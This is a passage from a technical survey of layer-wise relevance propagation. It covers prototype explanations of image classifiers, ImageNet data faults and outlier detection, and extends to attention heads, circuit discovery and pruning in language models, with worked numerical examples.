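Here $\nu$ is a concept relevance vector and $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. Cloud $i$ is centred at $\mu_i^k$, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ describes how much each channel's relevance varies and which channels vary together. The weights $\lambda_i^k$ add up to 1 and give the share of the class in each cloud. The analyst chooses the number of clouds. The fitting algorithm starts from k-means clusters and adjusts the centres, covariances and weights to make the training vectors as probable as possible.

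The centre of each cloud is a prototype. Because it is an average, it seldom matches a real image exactly, so Dreyer and colleagues display the training images closest to it. If a class has only one cloud, the prototype is the average vector of the class, which is a row of the class-by-unit table computed from shares. If it has several, each prototype is the average of one cloud.

The log-likelihood $\log p^k(\nu)$ measures how typical a new prediction is of the class. A value far below those of the training images marks an outlier. The closest prototype is the one whose cloud has the highest density at $\nu$. The difference $\Delta = \nu - \mu_i^k$ shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual.

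### A flamingo with too much water

Suppose a layer has three channels, for feathers, red and water:

| | Feathers | Red | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| New prediction | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The network relied on feathers as much as usual, but less on red and more on water. How unusual this is depends on the covariance matrix, which enters the density through the squared distance:

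$$\delta = \Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$$

The three shares add up to 1, so red and water determine feathers, and a Gaussian over red and water is enough. If each of them has a standard deviation of 0.15, both differences are two standard deviations. The result still depends on how the two concepts vary together in the training images:

| Correlation between red and water | Squared distance | Flamingos at least this unusual |
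|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | practically none |
| 0 | 8 | 1.8% |
| −0.8 | 4.4 | 11% |

If the correlation is −0.8, pictures with more relevance on water usually have less on red, so the new prediction is only slightly unusual. If the correlation is 0.8, the two usually rise and fall together, so the same differences make the prediction an extreme outlier. Checking each concept separately would not distinguish these two cases.

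Dreyer and colleagues examined a flamingo image whose likelihood was slightly below the ordinary range. Its closest prototype represented flamingos standing in water, but the image had even more relevance on water and less on red than the prototype.

Shares can make one concept appear underused just because another has grown. If the raw relevances were 4, 4 and 12, the shares would be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Red's share would then be 0.2 below the prototype's, even if a raw relevance of 4 was normal for a flamingo.

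### Problems the prototypes revealed in ImageNet

Dreyer and colleagues computed prototypes for three networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. Many of the prototypes matched visible varieties of a class. Hens separated by colour, and polar bears by whether they were on ice, in water or against a grey background. Other prototypes pointed to faults in the training data:

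- **Wrong labels.** The class "tiger cat" had a prototype of tigers, "lacewing" had one of Leopard Lacewing butterflies, which are a different kind of insect, and "passenger car", meant for railway carriages, had buses and cars. The creators of ImageNet had collected images by keyword search, which probably caused these mix-ups.
- **Accidental companions.** One prototype for "tennis ball" had high relevance on dog channels, and one for "white wolf" on fence channels. Cats appeared in prototypes for both "carton" and "bucket".
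- **Blurred images.** Two of the eight prototypes for "Windsor tie" had high relevance on a channel for blur, as did prototypes for "milk can" and for a species of duck. These classes contain many low-resolution images.
- **Cropping.** A pickelhaube is a spiked German helmet. One of its prototypes consisted of soldiers whose heads were outside the picture, probably because of the random cropping used in training. The channel for dome shapes had almost no relevance, while channels for uniforms had a lot.

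In the "carton" class, the most characteristic channel of the single prototype responded to the Chinese watermark that heatmap clustering had already found. PCX shows that the watermark is part of how the network normally recognises cartons. However, the evidence from one channel can be ambiguous. In the analysis with eight prototypes, a channel for spider webs and other thin lines was relevant, and Dreyer and colleagues note that either the watermark or the printing on the boxes could have activated it.

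The watermark also appears in other classes, for example on some pictures representing a prototype of "bucket". *Mark My Words* (2023) found that it affects many ImageNet classes and that all the popular networks in the study were sensitive to it. Leaving out the most sensitive internal representations when adapting a network to a new task reduced its reliance on watermarks without a significant loss of performance.

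The pictures of cats in cartons formed a cluster of outliers when the class was modelled with one Gaussian, but with eight they had their own prototype, so a new picture of a cat in a carton would count as typical. The network was highly confident that these pictures showed cartons, and much of the relevance for "carton" was on cat channels. Painting out the cats and measuring the change in the score would show how much the predictions depended on them.

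Prototypes can also be compared between classes. In VGG-16, the prototypes for two songbirds, the brambling and the robin, had a cosine similarity of 80%. The network relied on orange-brown areas for both birds, but a grey and white spotted texture counted mainly towards the brambling. It relied on the eye equally for hens and roosters, but more on red for roosters.

### Testing prototypes on related species

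There are no labels for a network's true strategies, so Dreyer and colleagues used animal species instead. They picked eight species from one family, such as terriers or snakes, and computed one prototype for each. Coverage is the percentage of new predictions whose closest prototype belonged to the right species, and guessing would give 12.5%. For outlier detection, they added five other species from the same family and measured how well the likelihood separated these from the original eight. On this measure, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

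They repeated both tests with seven random selections from each of seven families. They measured stability separately, by computing five prototypes per class on different subsets of the data and comparing the results. The table gives the scores for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 in that order, averaged over layers:

| Vectors from | Coverage | Outlier detection | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
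| LRP, epsilon rule | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 |
| Gradient times input | 56.2, 66.3, 50.8 | 70.4, 78.3, 72.9 | 91.8, 90.7, 84.1 |
| LRP, z-plus and epsilon | 42.3, 56.5, 50.2 | 65.6, 73.3, 68.2 | 98.1, 99.0, 99.0 |
| Maximum activation | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 |
| Mean activation | 24.8, 41.6, 36.1 | 55.8, 60.8, 60.2 | 98.7, 98.8, 92.8 |

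Relevance separated the species far better than activation did. But on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, LRP with the epsilon rule did about as well as gradient times input, as expected, because the two methods are nearly equivalent in ReLU networks. On EfficientNet, which uses a different activation function, LRP did clearly better.

The third row applies z-plus in the convolutional layers and epsilon in the fully connected ones, a common choice for producing clear heatmaps. This combination gave worse coverage than epsilon alone in all three networks. One likely reason is that z-plus discards negative evidence.

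Activation prototypes were mostly more stable than those from LRP with epsilon, although mean activation was less stable on EfficientNet. High stability is easier when all channels have similar values. For instance, the vectors (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, even though they rank the channels in opposite orders. The activation prototypes were much closer to uniform than the LRP ones, so their stability is weak evidence that they describe the network well.

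Relevance's advantage in coverage may come partly from the fact that relevance, unlike activation, depends on which class score the explanation starts from. This makes separating species easier than finding different strategies within a species, where every explanation starts from the same score.

Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether the prototypes affect the output. They set the most relevant channels of the closest class prototype to zero one after another and measured how far the class score fell. LRP with epsilon scored 12.2, 14.2 and 7.4 on the three networks, against 11.1, 13.1 and 5.9 for mean activation. The gap is much smaller than for coverage, so activations were nearly as good for identifying channels that affect the score, even though they were poor at separating the species.

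Using a Gaussian mixture instead of plain k-means raised coverage from 55.7 to 56.4 on VGG-16 and from 66.9 to 71.3 on EfficientNet. The outlier detection score on EfficientNet rose from 77.6 to 82.8, almost entirely because of the covariance matrices, since moving the cluster centres without using the covariances gave only 77.7.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on birds will assign a bird species even to a photograph of a bedroom. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether PCX could detect such inputs by their low likelihood under the predicted class. They compared PCX with three established methods. Softmax confidence is the probability of the predicted class, Energy combines the scores of all classes into one number, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far the activations are from those typical of a class.

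Each value below is an average over the three networks and four collections of unfamiliar images. CUB-200 has images of 200 bird species, and CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes. The ImageNet test used only the first 50 classes.

| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
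| PCX, distance to prototype | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

PCX was best on CUB-200, while Energy did slightly better on the other two datasets. Energy's low average on CUB-200 came mostly from EfficientNet, where it scored only 47.7 on one collection of scenes. PCX was still about three points ahead on each of the other two networks.

PCX used only one Gaussian per class here, so these results don't show that several prototypes per class are useful. The images were also very different from the training data. Recognising an unknown species from a familiar family was much harder in the earlier test, with scores between 71 and 83. However, that test averaged over all layers, while this one used only the last convolutional layer.

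PCX can also help to explain its own failures. In VGG-16, the likelihood failed to identify one photograph from a collection of scenes as unfamiliar, and it passed as a typical "Windsor tie". Comparing the photograph with the closest prototype showed that blur was the most relevant concept for both, which exposed a fault in the network.

### Cars and floods in disaster images

Heydari and colleagues extended PCX from classification to segmentation and detection, using drone images from a flood in Germany's Ahr valley. They computed one concept relevance vector for each predicted flood area or car and clustered the vectors as before.

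The four prototypes for cars, fitted to a YOLOv6 network with 435 training images, represented white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. They may have separated by colour because the analysis used a layer at the very start of the network, where channels often respond to colours and edges. A deeper layer might have grouped the cars differently.

The blurry cars made up 11% of the training samples, and their prototype had a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the average car. Heydari and colleagues interpret this as a data quality problem and suggest warning users when a new detection belongs to this group. But a similarity so close to −1 means the relevances had nearly the same proportions with opposite signs. This could partly reflect low detection scores rather than a separate way of recognising cars.

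In one validation image, the network mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX marked the detection as an outlier because a channel for the side windows of white vehicles had far more relevance than in the closest prototype. This example shows how an unusual relevance pattern can expose a mistake, but not how many mistakes PCX would catch or how many correct detections it would also mark as outliers.

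Ten flood prototypes for a PIDNet network separated long, narrow floods from wide areas of water and from small floods in streets. Two prototypes were less similar to the average and probably contained unusual floods. Heydari and colleagues call their work a pilot study, and the flood prototypes in particular depend on their own reading of the example images.

### How many prototypes to use

More prototypes describe a class in more detail. With one prototype for "fireboat", the closest pictures showed boats spraying water, but with two or four, boats that were not spraying had their own prototype. As the number of prototypes grew, coverage and outlier detection improved but stability fell. The number of prototypes barely changed how much removing the most relevant channels affected the score, except when Dreyer and colleagues removed only the top 10%, where more prototypes helped.

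No automatic rule sets the number of prototypes, and too many can split a single strategy into groups that change with the data. The cats in cartons went from outliers to a prototype of their own, so it is worth comparing several settings before treating a prediction as typical.

The covariance matrices set a practical limit because, for 512 channels, each contains 131,328 separate values. An ImageNet class has around 1,300 training images, so eight prototypes have about 160 images each on average. CUB-200 has about 30 training images per species, which is far too few to estimate how 512 channels vary together.

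With 30 vectors, the estimated covariance matrix can't be inverted, because the vectors don't vary in most directions. Software usually solves this by adding a small constant to the diagonal, but the likelihood then depends partly on that constant. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that covariance estimates become unstable with few data points. Measuring the plain distance to a prototype avoids the problem, and on CUB-200 it scored only 0.9 points lower than the likelihood.

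Rare strategies are the most affected. A mixture model could easily absorb a group of ten images, like those in the datasets of Delzer and Bender, into a larger cloud, or fit it with its own cloud whose shape is mostly due to chance.

### Typical predictions can be wrong

The likelihood measures whether the network is using its usual strategy, not whether that strategy is sound, so a mistake appears more typical the more often it occurs in the training data. A carton with a watermark can have a high likelihood because the training data contained many such cartons. If tigers have their own prototype in the class "tiger cat", a new tiger can also have a high likelihood for that class.

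Some outliers are classified correctly, so rejecting every outlier would also discard correct predictions. Dreyer and colleagues found that an image of an ostrich behind a fence had a low likelihood, although VGG-16 classified it correctly. The fence channels had much more relevance than in the closest prototype. ResNet-18 also correctly classified a sleeping tiger cat on a blanket with a jaguar pattern, although the closest prototype consisted of tigers.

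A person therefore has to inspect the prototypes and decide which represent acceptable strategies. This takes far less work than judging every prediction, because the judgement on a prototype can be applied to new predictions closest to it. For example, predictions closest to a prototype of blurred ties could come with a warning, even if their likelihood is high. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) likewise rely on developers and medical experts to decide whether unusual samples and concepts reveal a fault.

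Once experts have identified an artefact in a few images, Pahde and colleagues use them to find others. As in ClArC, they compute a concept activation vector $h$ for the artefact, then rank the other images by $h^\top a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the list of activations. Experts check the highest-ranked images, correct the labels and repeat with a new vector. Ranking by relevance instead of activation makes the search specific to a class.

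## Relevance summaries for language models

Researchers developed most dataset-level LRP methods for convolutional image classifiers. Applying them to language models requires propagation rules for operations that these classifiers lack. It also requires averaging over parts of the network instead of parts of the input, because texts have no fixed positions.

### Attention heads and tokens

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of activations called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small fully connected network, processes each token separately.

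A head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, which gives a score $x_i$ for each of them. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}} \qquad\qquad O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$$

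Here $A_{ji}$ is the attention weight $s_i$ that token $j$ gives to token $i$, and $V_{ip}$ is entry $p$ of token $i$'s value vector. Normalisation layers divide the activations by a measure of their overall size, which keeps them on a similar scale.

### New rules for three operations

The older rules assume that each contribution is an activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Softmax, products of two activations and normalisation all break this assumption. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for each.

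The difficulty with softmax is that its output is not zero when its inputs are. If all $N$ scores are zero, every attention weight is $1/N$, so part of the output behaves like a bias. Passing relevance straight through, as LRP does for a ReLU, can assign relevance to a score of zero. The next step then divides by that score, and the relevance explodes. AttnLRP lets the hidden bias absorb some of the relevance instead:

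$$R_i = x_i \left( R^s_i - s_i \sum_j R^s_j \right)$$

$R^s_i$ is the relevance of attention weight $s_i$. Suppose scores of 0 and 1.10 give weights of 0.25 and 0.75, with relevances of 0.5 and 3.5. The first score receives $0 \cdot (0.5 - 1) = 0$ and the second $1.10 \cdot (3.5 - 3) = 0.55$. The bias absorbs the remaining 3.45 of the total relevance of 4, so this step does not strictly conserve relevance. Passing the relevance straight through would conserve it but give 0.5 to a score of zero. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the step below would then multiply the contributions to that score by $0.5/10^{-6} = 500{,}000$. On one passage about Mount Everest, two earlier ways of handling softmax produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

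In the product $A_{ji}V_{ip}$, both factors depend on the input. If an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 produce an output of 2 with relevance 2, applying the epsilon rule to each factor would give 2 to both and double the total. AttnLRP gives each factor half, or 1. This is the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero.

Doubling all the activations entering a normalisation layer hardly changes its output, so gradient times input adds up to almost zero and the bias absorbs nearly all the relevance. AttnLRP avoids this by treating the divisor as a constant and passing the relevance through unchanged. In the remaining layers, it uses the epsilon rule for linear steps and passes relevance unchanged through activation functions.

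An earlier method, CP-LRP, also treated the divisor as a constant, but it did the same with the attention weights, so all relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys. CP-LRP can therefore show what information a head carried, but not why the head attended to one token rather than another.

### How well AttnLRP ranks tokens

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods with a deletion test on LLaMa 2-7b. They replaced tokens in order of relevance, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area is better. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short texts, they measured how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer.

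| Method | Film reviews, area | Wikipedia, area | SQuAD, Mixtral 8x7b | SQuAD, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP performed far better than gradient times input. Its lead over CP-LRP was small on Flan-T5-XL but large on Mixtral, which uses additional softmax functions to choose between expert networks. The SQuAD test is based on the assumption that a model relies only on the words in the answer, which the researchers acknowledge is not quite true.

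These tests score input tokens, so they provide little evidence about the relevance of units inside the model. For those units, the researchers give examples from Phi-1.5, a smaller model. The model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons responded to sentences about cold. Switching this neuron off and strongly amplifying another, which promoted words for sweets, made the model write about a candy store. The neurons clearly influenced the output, but a few chosen prompts don't show how reliable the relevance ranking is.

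Later work has extended the rules and made them easier to apply. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) presents the relevance of token positions as missing from earlier rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of elementary operations that software records for computing gradients, aiming to make LRP independent of the architecture. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses rules close to AttnLRP's to compute the mean absolute relevance of each input to a forecasting model. Averaging works there because each input is the same variable in every sample, which is not true of words in a prompt.

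### Averaging over heads

Heads, like channels, can be compared across inputs whose positions don't correspond. A head's relevance for one prediction is the sum over all tokens $i$ and all entries $k$ of its output $z^h$:

$$R^h(x) = \sum_i \sum_k R(z^h_{ik})$$

The average of $R^h$ over many prompts from one task summarises the head's role in that task. The same method works for a neuron or a learned feature, without the sum over $k$.

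Take two heads and three prompts of different lengths, each asking for a fact stated in the text:

| Prompt | Head 1, by token | Head 1, total | Head 2, by token | Head 2, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 4, 0 | 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 3, −3, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 0 | 3 | 0, −1 | −1 |
| Mean | | 4 | | 0 |

Averaging by position would spread head 1's relevance over the first, second and fourth tokens. Its totals show that it supports the answer every time. Head 2 has a mean of zero because its effects cancel, both within the second prompt and between the first and third. Counting only positive relevance gives head 2 totals of 1, 3 and 0, with a mean of 1.33. This shows that the head is active but hides that it opposes the answer in the third prompt.

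### Heads that read and heads that remember

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used such averages to separate heads that take an answer from the prompt from heads that supply it from the model's training. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it.

In the open-book condition, the prompt contained a text with a deliberately false answer, such as a passage describing the boxer Mike Tyson as a firefighter. A model that gives the false answer must have taken it from the text. In the closed-book condition, there was no text, and the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They computed each head's positive relevance with AttnLRP and took the difference between the two averages:

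$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\left[R^h(\text{false answer})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\left[R^h(\text{true answer})\right]$$

If the three prompts above are the open-book condition, the positive averages are 4 for head 1 and 1.33 for head 2. If their closed-book averages are 1 and 5, the differences are 3 and −3.67, so head 1 is an in-context head and head 2 is a parametric head. The researchers took the 100 heads at each end of the ranking, roughly 10 to 15% of each model's heads. These heads differ most between the two conditions, but they aren't necessarily the most important. A head that averages 10 in both conditions would score zero, the same as an unused head.

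The researchers tested the lists by switching heads off. In Llama, removing 20 heads of the type that mattered for a condition lowered recall, a measure of how much of the correct answer appears in the response, by 14 to 64%, depending on the dataset and condition. Removing 100 lowered it by 44 to 69%, while removing random heads had almost no effect. The researchers chose the heads using one dataset, NQ-Swap, but recall fell by a similar amount on another, TriviaQA. Removing 20 in-context heads lowered recall about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention weights alone.

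Removing parametric heads hardly affected open-book answers, but removing in-context heads also harmed closed-book answers, for which there was no text to read. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some in-context heads processed the question, so they summed the relevance of each head's attention weights on the question's tokens, and separately on the tokens of the answer in the text. CP-LRP cannot do this because it gives attention weights no relevance. Heads with high relevance on the question, which the researchers call task heads, were most common in the middle layers, while retrieval heads, with high relevance on the answer, were most common in later layers.

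The researchers then tried to trigger each function on its own, using biographies built from data on 4,255 people:

- They recorded the outputs of task heads while the model read a question, then inserted them while it read another person's biography with no question. The models answered the missing question, with recall of 88 to 95%. This was 79 percentage points better on average than with random heads.
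- They inserted outputs of parametric heads, recorded from a statement about one person, into a question about another. The models gave the first person's details more often than with random heads, by 30 points on average, but recall was only 44% for Mistral and 35% for Gemma.
- They raised the attention of retrieval heads to a poem title hidden in a biography. The models copied it, with an average gain of 83 points.

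The evidence is therefore strong for task and retrieval heads and weaker for parametric heads. Factual knowledge is also stored in MLPs, which the study left out.

A classifier trained on the retrieval heads' outputs could also detect whether an answer came from the text or from the model's memory. It ranked a text-based answer above a memory-based one 94 to 98% of the time. The heads' attention weights located the source word in 84 to 97% of cases. A full AttnLRP pass located it in 96 to 99% of cases but takes extra computation.

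### Circuits and activation patching

A list of relevant heads does not show which parts of a model are sufficient for a task. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a small subnetwork that carries out a specific task. The standard way to find a circuit's parts is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on an original prompt and on a patch prompt that calls for a different answer, copies one component's activation from the patch run into the original run, and measures how much the output changes.

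A common test is indirect object identification. The model should complete "When Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The patch prompt swaps the names. If patching a head makes "Tom" more likely relative to "Anna", the head helps determine the answer.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by its gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient $g$ with the context vector $c$, which is relevance divided by activation:

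$$\text{attribution patching: } (a' - a)^\top g \qquad\qquad \text{RelP: } (a' - a)^\top c$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the component's activations for the original and patch prompts. With LRP-0 in a ReLU network without biases, $g$ and $c$ are equal, so any gain in a transformer comes from the special rules.

The LRP rules matter in normalisation layers because they make the context differ from the gradient. Suppose a layer divides activations of 7 and 1 by their root mean square, which is 5, so the first output is 1.4. The gradient of that output with respect to the first activation is only 0.004, because raising the activation also raises the divisor. The context is 1/5 = 0.2, because LRP holds the divisor constant.

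| New value of the first activation | True change in output | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | −0.028 | −1.4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.024 | −1.2 |

Attribution patching misses nearly all of the effect in both cases. RelP's estimate is exact in the first case but three times too large in the second, where the real divisor falls from 5 to 1.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 prompt pairs and eight models, and calculated how well the estimates correlated with activation patching. Four of the models show the range of results:

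| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | attribution patching | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| | RelP | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | attribution patching | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| | RelP | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | attribution patching | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| | RelP | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | attribution patching | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
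| | RelP | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, often by a wide margin for MLPs. The gains for attention outputs were mostly smaller, and RelP used no special rule for attention. Its correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Only one model of that size was tested, so it isn't clear whether size was the cause, but the good results on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

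### Circuits of learned features

The components in a circuit can also be features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find such circuits in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The task was to choose a verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Because the prompts followed templates, each position had a similar role in every prompt, so the researchers could average relevance by position as well as by feature. They used 300 prompts to find the circuits and 100 others to test them.

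A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit $C$ is active:

$$F(C) = \frac{L(C) - L(\varnothing)}{L(M) - L(\varnothing)}$$

$L(M)$ measures how strongly the full model favours the right verb form, and $L(\varnothing)$ measures the same thing when average values replace all activations. If $L(M) = 4$, $L(\varnothing) = 1$, and the circuit alone reaches 3.4, the circuit's faithfulness is $(3.4 - 1)/(4 - 1) = 0.8$.

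About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 ordinary neurons to account for half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps per estimate. However, performance collapsed when the researchers removed the part of the residual stream that the autoencoders fail to reproduce, so the named features alone were not enough to perform the task. The evaluation also left out the first third of each circuit, where components often respond to particular words that may not recur in the test prompts.

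The documentation of LXT, a library for AttnLRP, suggests combining relevance with Activation Maximization to label such features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) also uses feature attribution to find circuits, but takes its features from transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates an MLP's output from its input instead of reproducing the activations it is given.

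Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, used transcoders to describe features in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Their attribution method is not called LRP, but it holds attention, normalisation and activation functions constant, much as CP-LRP does. The basic contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation on the prompt multiplied by a connection strength that is the same for every prompt.

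The first method, WeightLens, uses only the fixed part. It finds words with unusually strong connections to a feature and keeps those that activate the feature when the model reads them. This produced descriptions for 59% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma and 25% in Llama. The remaining features depend too much on context to be described this way.

The second method, CircuitLens, takes 100 texts that activate a feature to different degrees and finds the earlier features and attention heads that contributed in each. It then groups the texts by the proportion of contributors they share. If the contributors are A, B and C in one text and B, C and D in another, the texts share two of the four contributors, so their similarity is 0.5. A language model then describes each group. The grouping resembles PURE, which splits image units by their contributions from the layer below, but CircuitLens's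 similarity score ignores the size of each contribution.

One feature in layer 12 of Gemma was active on many unrelated words. The contributing tokens showed that these words referred to something already mentioned, often after "the" or "this". Features in layer 7 split into 4.5 groups on average, compared with 1.05 in layer 0, so many features in the middle of the network probably have several triggers. In automated tests judged by a language model, CircuitLens produced far fewer very unclear descriptions than methods that use only activations. But changing a single feature rarely affected the output as its description implied, whichever method produced the description.

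Averages over texts also depend on which texts the analyst chooses. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that connection strengths averaged over a dataset often differed greatly from the fixed ones in earlier work. Their own descriptions were best with a dataset of 2.3 billion tokens, though those from 24 million tokens were still competitive.

### Pruning by relevance

Another way to find a circuit is to prune the components outside it. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score the heads of translation models and concluded that a few specialised heads contributed most, so others could be removed. Hatefi and colleagues (2025) proposed attribution-guided pruning for compression, circuit discovery and targeted correction. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues credit that work with showing that LRP supports compression and circuit discovery, but *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves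 Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Hatefi and colleagues' method as using Integrated Gradients.

One set of averages can serve all three purposes. Suppose three neurons have these mean relevances:

| Neuron | Ordinary text | One task | Insulting replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Compression would remove neuron 3, which doesn't matter for anything in the table. A circuit for the task would keep neuron 1. Correction would remove neuron 2, because it contributes to insults but hardly to anything else. Removing neuron 1 might also reduce insults but would damage the rest of the model. Correction therefore works only if some units contribute to the unwanted behaviour and little else. Such units may not exist, since VGG-16 used the same channel for watermarks and whiskers.

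A fast ranking can also discard parts that matter only in combination. Gu and colleagues found that heavy pruning with gradient-based attribution patching dropped heads that cooperate with others in the indirect object task. They used attribution patching only to narrow down the candidates and made the final choice with a slower, more faithful method. This two-step approach kept those heads and was 46% faster than the baseline methods. RelP could also narrow down the candidates, but they did not test it. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* avoids the approximation by switching off each head in turn and measuring the increase in the model's error.

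### Larger models and longer answers

The Atlas covers models with seven to nine billion parameters, RelP covers models with 70 million to seven billion, and *Circuit Insights* covers models up to about two billion. The largest model in the AttnLRP tests is Mixtral 8x7b, for which the researchers examined only the relevance of input tokens. None of these studies includes a current frontier model. LRP requires access to a model's weights and activations, which companies seldom give outsiders for their strongest systems. It is unknown whether such models have similar task and retrieval heads, or whether RelP's estimates would remain accurate in them.

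The tasks are also much simpler than what these models now do. RelP's experiments explain a single next token and need a matching patch prompt, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave free-form text to future work. In a long answer, every token has its own relevances, and a head's role may change during the answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues this for retrieval heads, and a fixed list averaged over prompts cannot represent such changes.

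When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the analyst must also choose which token to explain. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that the final answer, though the obvious choice, is a poor one. The attribution signal saturated in every such model tested, probably because the written reasoning had already determined the answer. Pruning by this signal destroyed the models' ability to reason but barely changed how well they predicted ordinary text, so a standard check would have missed the damage. The effects of single neurons also cancelled out, and the study could not trace importance to groups smaller than about 100 neurons or separate neurons that mattered for reasoning from those that mattered for text in general.

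## Whether relevance scores reflect what the network computes

Averaging relevance over many inputs reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose that a feature's relevance contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 in each sample. The noise in the mean over 100 samples then has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$. If the method also overstates the feature's relevance by 0.5 every time, the mean will still be about 0.5 too high, however many samples are averaged.

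Even random errors don't always cancel. Datasets contain many similar images, so their errors are seldom independent. If the noise in each sample has a standard deviation of 2 and the noise in any two samples has a correlation of 0.1, the noise in the mean over 100 samples is 0.66 instead of 0.2, and adding more samples can't bring it below 0.63. Noise also remains in the mean absolute relevance, because taking absolute values makes every error positive. With the same noise, normally distributed, a feature with a true relevance of zero has a mean absolute relevance of about 1.6.

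Most objections to LRP concern systematic errors, so they apply to summaries as much as to single heatmaps. The objections also differ on what counts as a correct result, since LRP has no agreed ground truth.

### Relevance and removal

In the two-input network, $x_1$ has zero relevance for both (1, 2) and (2, 1), yet setting it to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 4 in the first case and from 2.5 to 2 in the second. Its mean relevance is therefore 0, even though removing it lowers the output by 0.75 on average.

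LRP's defenders can answer that relevance measures how the output is shared among the inputs, not how it responds to a change in them. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) describes relevance this way. Removal effects can't serve as shares because they don't add up to the output. For the input (1, 2), removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 5, a total of 6, but the output is only 5.

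This defence of the method is good, but it limits what a summary can prove. Zero relevance across a dataset is not evidence that the network would work equally well without the feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal misinterpretation as a common failure. It traces many failures to choices that researchers leave unstated, and includes a checklist for reporting attributions.

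### The choice of rule

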